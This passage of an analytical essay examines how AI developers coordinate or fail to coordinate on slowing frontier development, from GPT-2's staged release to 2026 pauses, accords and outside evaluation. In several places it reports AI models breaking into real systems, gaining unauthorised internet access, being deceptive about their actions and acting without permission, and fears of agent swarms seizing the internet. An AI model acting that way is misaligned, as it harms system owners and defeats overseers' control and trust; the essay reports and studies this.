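| November | OpenAI | Published the full GPT-2 |

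OpenAI's releases gave everybody else a limit: publish nothing bigger than OpenAI had. Some groups kept to it without sharing OpenAI's view of the danger. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Grover's lead author was not worried about his model either, and held back the largest version partly because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way." At Hugging Face, one employee said releasing a big model would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much.

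Model size made a good focal point because anyone could check it, but it was a poor measure of danger. Grover wrote better fake news than GPT-2, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

### The student who changed his mind

In June, Leahy came close to publishing what he believed was a copy of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He distrusted big organisations that hoarded information, so OpenAI's secrecy made the project more attractive to him. He announced that he would publish the model unless somebody talked him out of it.

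Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy and now at Anthropic, explained to Leahy how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He then talked to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 would do little harm, but he cared more that AI researchers learn to accept caution, so that developers of far more dangerous models would not feel rushed.

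Leahy agreed completely. He did not want to become the famous first example of someone who refused to cooperate, so he did not release his model, which turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. The argument that persuaded him was about what researchers would come to expect of one another, and it would have applied equally if GPT-2 had been harmless.

### Why the delay ended

Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to wait than universities did. A company can block a paper in its internal review, and it employs lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worry about the consequences of a release. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. This fits most of the cases, but Salesforce, a company, and the largely academic Grover team are exceptions.

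However, companies did not always act as a unit, so a rival trying to predict what Google would do needed to know which part of the company was deciding. Google's cloud-computing team gave free computing to Leahy and to the Brown students, apparently to show off Google's chips, and asked the students to publish quietly. In January 2020, Google's researchers held back their own chatbot model, citing concerns about safety and bias.

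Most of this coordination happened in public, with very little direct contact. The Grover team did not talk to OpenAI before its first release. Neither did Salesforce, though it consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and other groups. The Brown students had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice but received no answer. In March, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI had held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. They reached no agreement, but one senior manager left keen to explore adding such a check.

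Each release weakened the case for waiting. The Grover team published its largest model in September because comparable ones were already available, and a senior OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success because malicious users had to wait four to seven months before they could download anything similar.

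That is some evidence that rivals can hold back without an agreement, but the groups that waited lost only a few months of scientific credit, and publishing early would have risked bad publicity. A developer that delays a leading model today may lose customers to its rivals.

### Five factors and a plan for pausing

In July 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is A's confidence in its rival. The other four correspond to the four payoffs in the pacing game, so the effect of a one-point change in each is easy to work out.

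| Factor | Change in the pacing game | Confidence A needs in order to pace |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but A's confidence in B rises | 67%, as before |
| Shared upside | Both pacing pays 11 instead of 10 | 57% |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone pays 1 instead of 0 | 60% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 7 instead of 8 | 57% |
| Shared downside | Both racing pays 3 instead of 4 | 60% |

Even if a developer cannot win its rivals' trust, it can make pacing more attractive, for instance by sharing the benefits of safety research.

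In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a procedure that frontier developers could follow:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
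5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

A failed test would then work like the cook's announcement at the picnic. Everyone would learn of the danger and know that everyone else was now supposed to pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. One relies on public pressure, another on an agreement among developers, a third on a single auditor that tests several developers' models, and the fourth on law.

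Alaga and Schuett acknowledge several gaps in their pausing scheme. They do not define when a model has failed or which models count as similar, so nobody could yet say who had to pause. The tests take time, which gives developers a reason to skip them. Nobody monitors developers in the voluntary version, so it depends on goodwill unless they accept whistleblower programmes or outside investigators. Developers also cannot restrict access to a model after publishing its weights. Competitors that agree to pause together may break antitrust law, though Alaga and Schuett think passing notices through a third party might reduce that risk.

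In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers went on to adopt the parts of the scheme that a company can carry out alone, such as the capability thresholds and halting conditions in many of their safety policies. A duty to pause because of a rival's test result is much harder to find.

### Policies that depend on competitors

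Some safety policies make a company's conduct depend on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

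When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had hoped other companies would copy the old policy, and that within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly failed because nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high.

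Rivals can coordinate around a threshold only if they can all recognise when a model has crossed it. Anthropic also cited slow government action and safeguards no company could achieve alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) includes three commitments about competitors. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

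- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can.
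- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

In a close race with one careless competitor, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't promise to.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay "more protective than the other AI developer." In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

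The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a looser condition. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

### Do such clauses help or hurt?

A company that announces how it will respond to its rivals becomes easier to predict, and its clause can discourage cheating. Take the version of the game in which racing alone yields 12, and suppose payoffs build up evenly over time. If B starts racing as soon as it notices that A has, A gets the higher rate only until then. If B reacts halfway through, A ends up with 8, less than the 10 it would have got by pacing. Racing first leaves A worse off whenever B reacts within the first three-quarters of the period. An unconditional promise to pace would not discourage cheating in this way.

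But the same clause also spreads racing from one company to others. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of racing for reasons of its own. If they ignore one another, all five will race once in 100,000 cases. If any one company's racing leads the others to race too, all five will race 41% of the time. A company that expects this may see little point in waiting for another company to start.

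The companies' clauses differ most in what happens when a developer is unsure about its rivals, which is most of the time. OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct before relaxing its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic's clause obliges it to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so it has no such obligation when that evidence is missing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a clause applies.

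OpenAI's wording therefore does more to stop a false rumour from starting a race. It also limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival, though the least careful developer would still determine the minimum standard. Anthropic's wording gives rivals a reason to be open, since a competitor that can demonstrate strong safety measures helps to bind Anthropic to them as well. But Anthropic is bound only if all its competitors do this, so a single secretive one is enough to leave it free.

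### Astra and the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. This was the kind of result that Alaga and Schuett had in mind. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which had followed OpenAI's lead in 2019.

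OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the work on Astra and on cyberattacks stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI released Astra to only a limited set of users.

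Under coordinated pausing, every developer with a similar model would have stopped too. OpenAI's own account suggests that it had no assurance of this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." Its example was a further pause in September, which it described as a real competitive cost. It named no rival that had paused with it.

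After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's report may have prompted Anthropic to look for such break-ins, or to disclose them. The break-ins themselves happened because several developers had built models that could hack and had tested them without adequate containment.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about its actions and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision normal, saying the model would not have been good for users. A company that ignored its rivals might have done the same.

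Thezvi suggested that Anthropic should reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or another company caught up. This would have been a clear case of tacit coordination, with one company holding back because another had. Anthropic's policy did not require it, because a temporary lead over OpenAI is far short of clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model.

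### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot limited what a model could do rather than who could use it. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

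Moonshot had a practical reason to choose this method, because it published the model's weights in November and so could not control who used it. OpenAI could keep Astra's full abilities and choose who used the model.

The two companies responded to the same problem within about two months of each other, but nothing in their accounts indicates that either was following the other. OpenAI acted on its own test results and a break-in by its own model, while Moonshot cited the risk of misuse. A common cause is the simpler explanation, because models in both countries had become good at hacking at around the same time. There is also no sign that other developers of open-weight models copied Moonshot's filtering.

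### From setting an example to setting standards

OpenAI has continued to act first and hope that others will follow. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman hoped other companies would develop their own versions. The spread of safety policies after 2023 gives some reason to expect that they will. But copying a document is much easier than matching a pause, and rivals may adopt similar documents without pausing when OpenAI does.

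OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared thresholds. In 2019 a researcher had mocked the caution over GPT-2 by pointing out that the model's perplexity on one test was only 0.8 better than the previous record. A common measure would make it easier to see when a model had passed a threshold, but it would not settle what the threshold should be. It could also show a close competitor how small an improvement it needed to catch up.

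By September, when several chief executives endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a formal standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

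ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the new body would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and might test models itself. If it tested models, it would resemble the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version and could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's clauses require. But those clauses concern every competitor with a highly capable model, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

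## The public statements of 2026 about slowing down

Developers that set an example and hope others will follow need to know whether their rivals would like to slow down. They found out in 2026, when the heads of four leading companies said publicly that AI should advance more slowly and more than 1,300 industry employees asked for the means to make that possible.

A rival can learn a lot from a public statement about slowing down, or almost nothing. Expressing a wish to slow down is not a commitment. A promise to slow down if others do is stronger, but nobody can test it until the others have slowed. A company that slows down first risks falling behind, so doing so reveals more about its intentions. Even then, rivals have only the company's word that it has slowed unless an outsider checks.

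| Date in 2026 | Event | What rivals could learn about pacing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Davos meeting | Two leaders would welcome a general slowdown |
| June | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* | Anthropic expects to slow down or pause if others verifiably do |
| 28 July | Employees' statement | Many staff want the option of slowing down |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and the replies | Four leaders favour pacing, and two promise to admit outside evaluators |
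| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promise safety controls, but no limit on speed |
| 15 October | METR team starts work inside Anthropic | An outsider can check one company |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Ten companies promise some outside testing, but no common limits |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic has delayed a training run |
| 3 December | Accord meeting | Six companies have dates for their safety controls |

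### From Davos to the employees' statement

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Fudenberg and Koh noted that both men favoured a general slowdown, and asked why the companies kept racing. Amodei published a long essay on AI's risks within days of the meeting (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). A rival could conclude that the two men would welcome a joint slowdown, but not that either would go first. Anthropic went further in June by making a conditional offer.

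The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, a distinction that thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers essential to the statement's success.

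On the first day, 1,134 people signed, nearly a quarter of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The blogger Willison gives a later count of 1,324. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, is that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

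Senior people were more willing to sign than those figures suggest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the statement partly reflected the views of management as well as staff.

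The named signatures made private opinions public. A researcher at Google could see which senior people at OpenAI wanted the option of a slowdown, and could assume they had seen the names from Google too. But the wording was ambiguous enough that people who expected to need a slowdown within months could sign alongside people who only wanted a contingency plan, so a signature revealed less about what the signer would do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger, while thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it attracted more signers.

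### Nine hours in September

In early September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California added to the pressure on the companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on every frontier developer to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties would verify. They did not propose a speed or a threshold, so the companies would still have had to find one that suited all of them.

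OpenAI said soon afterwards that it would work with other developers, with or without government support, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). It also promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, left the company. Coxon warned that people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade, TheWrap reported.

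On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

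He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

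Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depended on other people.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records the times of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had been missing from the July statement, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

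The four men answered the same essay in public over nine hours, so each could be fairly sure that the others had seen his answer. This brought their support for something called pacing close to common knowledge. Private messages between pairs of companies might never have achieved that.

They meant different things by slowing down. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety measures have costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

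Under Musk's version, capabilities would keep advancing inside the company, so it is not pacing in the sense used here. It would also lengthen the deployment lag, which makes cheating more profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The leaders could have gone some time without noticing the difference, like the students who gave the same office picture different names.

Even a sincere endorsement may not be very informative. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to pace or race. A company that planned to pace would certainly endorse pacing, while one that planned to race might do so nine times out of ten, because a short post costs little and looks responsible. B's endorsement then raises A's confidence only to

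0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) ≈ 0.53

which is well short of the two-thirds that A needs in the pacing game.

Who speaks for a company also matters. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind from day to day, so his endorsement did not show what his successor would do.

### Agreements without a speed limit

President Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. According to TheWrap, he told reporters that people were raising dangers that "won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". But on 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal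 force.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a committee of independent board members would oversee everything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

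None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These terms help explain how Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, could sign the accord, which he welcomed as a significant step.

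The accord also does little to help the companies verify one another's conduct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. B would therefore learn nothing from even an excellent audit of A unless A published the result or the companies' later standards required A to do so.

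CNA (2026) reported that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Rivals can see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but nobody can say exactly when a company has failed to "pace the frontier".

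Between the signing and that meeting, some of the same companies joined an international declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

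Google and Meta joined the accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft joined the Paris Call, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, but neither document obliges either company to slow down if the other does.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, eight days after Altman's endorsement, and resumed on 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since run frontier training without a live internet connection and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

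OpenAI carried out this pause rather than only promising it, and did not wait for a rival to join. But the pause was a response to a containment failure, like an earlier one after the Hugging Face breach. A rival could learn from it that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, which is different from slowing down a project that is going well so that safety research can catch up.

Anthropic's first step was to give evaluators access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six people from METR received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic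 concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

That last right matters because it gives rivals some warning if Anthropic hides too much. Other evaluators have less freedom: organisations in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

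On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had meanwhile moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

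This is the clearest recorded case of pacing so far. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would be giving up about half its lead.

Such an act should persuade a rival more than an endorsement does. Suppose 60% of companies that intended to pace would delay a run in this way, compared with 15% of companies that intended to race. Starting again from even odds, A's confidence in B would rise to

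0.3 / (0.3 + 0.075) = 0.8

which is enough for A to pace in the pacing game. The percentages are invented, and a sceptic could make the second one higher, since a company might delay a run because it was short of chips or not ready. The evidence for the delay is also Amodei's own account, although METR's staff are well placed to contradict it.

Anthropic had planned to start in November and announced the delay only on the last day of that month, so rivals that relied on public information could not have responded sooner. If Anthropic hoped they would reciprocate, it would have done better to announce the delay when it made the decision.

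Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

A 14-day wait would probably have a small effect. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and cannot start work on the next until the latest one is available to help. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and reduce the number of new models per year by about 13%. A 60-day wait would reduce it by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half. The real reductions would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research.

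Public releases continued during these months, though not at every company.

| Company | Releases after 12 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October |
| OpenAI | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by early December |
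| Anthropic | Had Claude Fable 5.2 on the market by November, then disclosed a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is the source for Google's release dates, which it contrasts with Anthropic's delay. Google's releases came after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace, and the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, topped an index of coding ability, according to Google. Meta had not promised to slow down.

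However, releases are an unreliable guide to how fast a company is developing AI. A company may release a model that it finished months ago while slowing work on the next, or withhold a model and use it to speed up its own research. Governments can also cause delays. In the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Nolan. A rival that saw only these interruptions might have thought the companies had chosen to slow down.

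### Measuring the pace from inside

Evidence about development itself is scarcer. Within a week of his first essay, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was doing. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Claude could lead about 26% of research and development tasks, up from zero in February, with people only supervising and giving general directions. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, and had recently devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety.

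Anthropic argued that any leading developer could regularly publish the same measures. If they all did, each could see whether the others were speeding up. But a version of Claude made the initial assessment, which people then checked, and companies might differ on what counts as a "task".

On 5 November METR, an outside organization, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that help from AI was the most likely explanation. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next year.

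These results do not show that Anthropic broke its word. METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, not with the weeks before Amodei's essay, and finished before the delay became public. But the results do show that any slowdown has to offset earlier acceleration. A company that has doubled its speed and then accepts a six-week delay may still be moving much faster than it was the year before.

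METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Rivals relying on the company's own account would have been misled, which shows what outside verification can add. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

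Emery and colleagues' model partly supports that reply, because revealing capabilities can intensify a close race. An evaluator that sees everything and publishes only its conclusion avoids some of that danger. But rivals then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself said that the public had to rely on it more than was ideal.

### An easy coordination problem?

Five months before the September replies, the researcher Grace (2026) questioned in *An easy coordination problem?* whether coordination was as hard as people assumed. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei were all racing while warning of a huge danger. They were also rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a champion at the negotiation game Diplomacy. Grace asked whether anyone thought that, if they decided together to pause, they would fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out the details of verification.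 She accepted that China's leader was one of those people, but wondered what exactly prevented the four from talking to him.

The events of 12 September support part of Grace's argument. Four rivals easily made their general wishes public once one of them had gone first. But Grace was asking what would happen if they decided to pause, and they have not decided to. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping. The lack of a pause could therefore be due as much to what they want as to any difficulty in coordinating.

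A slowdown also depends on people other than the four men. Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and in the five-company version of the pacing game, a single company that races leaves every pacer with nothing. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

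Of the objections to slowing down, Amodei takes competition from China most seriously. He wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, Freedom Bunker reported. How much slowing he supports therefore depends on Chinese progress, and rival American developers who estimate the lead differently may disagree about when they have reached the limit.

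According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's official response was hostile. Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei suggested starting with easier agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then moving to rules on testing, a limit on self-improvement and finally a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could make an incident on one side known to both, but it would not slow AI development on either side.

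Other critics doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that investors in Anthropic were paying for its reputation for safety, which the chief executive's essay reinforced. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace their development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they were only seeking favourable regulation.

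If investors reward companies for talking about safety, such talk becomes weaker evidence of what a company will do. But a company that slows down for selfish reasons is still slowing down. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Anthropic delayed its training run in the same month as its stock-market debut. Both companies probably gave something up by making these decisions. Investors also press companies to move faster, since they expect new models, and Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their initial price in November.

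Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, worried instead that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everybody else. He objected especially to letting them coordinate under an antitrust exemption. (The statements about slowing down have already led to a lawsuit.) Responding to the general problem of delay, Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation before it acted on safety. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution noted that even independent audits would remain voluntary and under company control until companies set out their commitments publicly.

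On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

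Amodei's second essay, published twelve days after that statement, gives Anthropic's case for staying in the race. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety measure to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then "become much more interested" in the measure. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

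In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that if disaster were six generations of Claude away, 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, among others, debated in November.

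The two sides also disagree about what one company could achieve by stopping alone. Anthropic argued in June that it would mainly change which company was in front, so the danger would remain and Anthropic would lose its influence. Supporters of SURA hope that a stop would alarm the public and change what rivals and governments do. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to settle the question, but it is a small test. If another developer postpones a comparable training run and cites Anthropic's delay as a reason, the case for stopping first will be stronger.

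## Unspoken coordination in other industries and the antitrust limit

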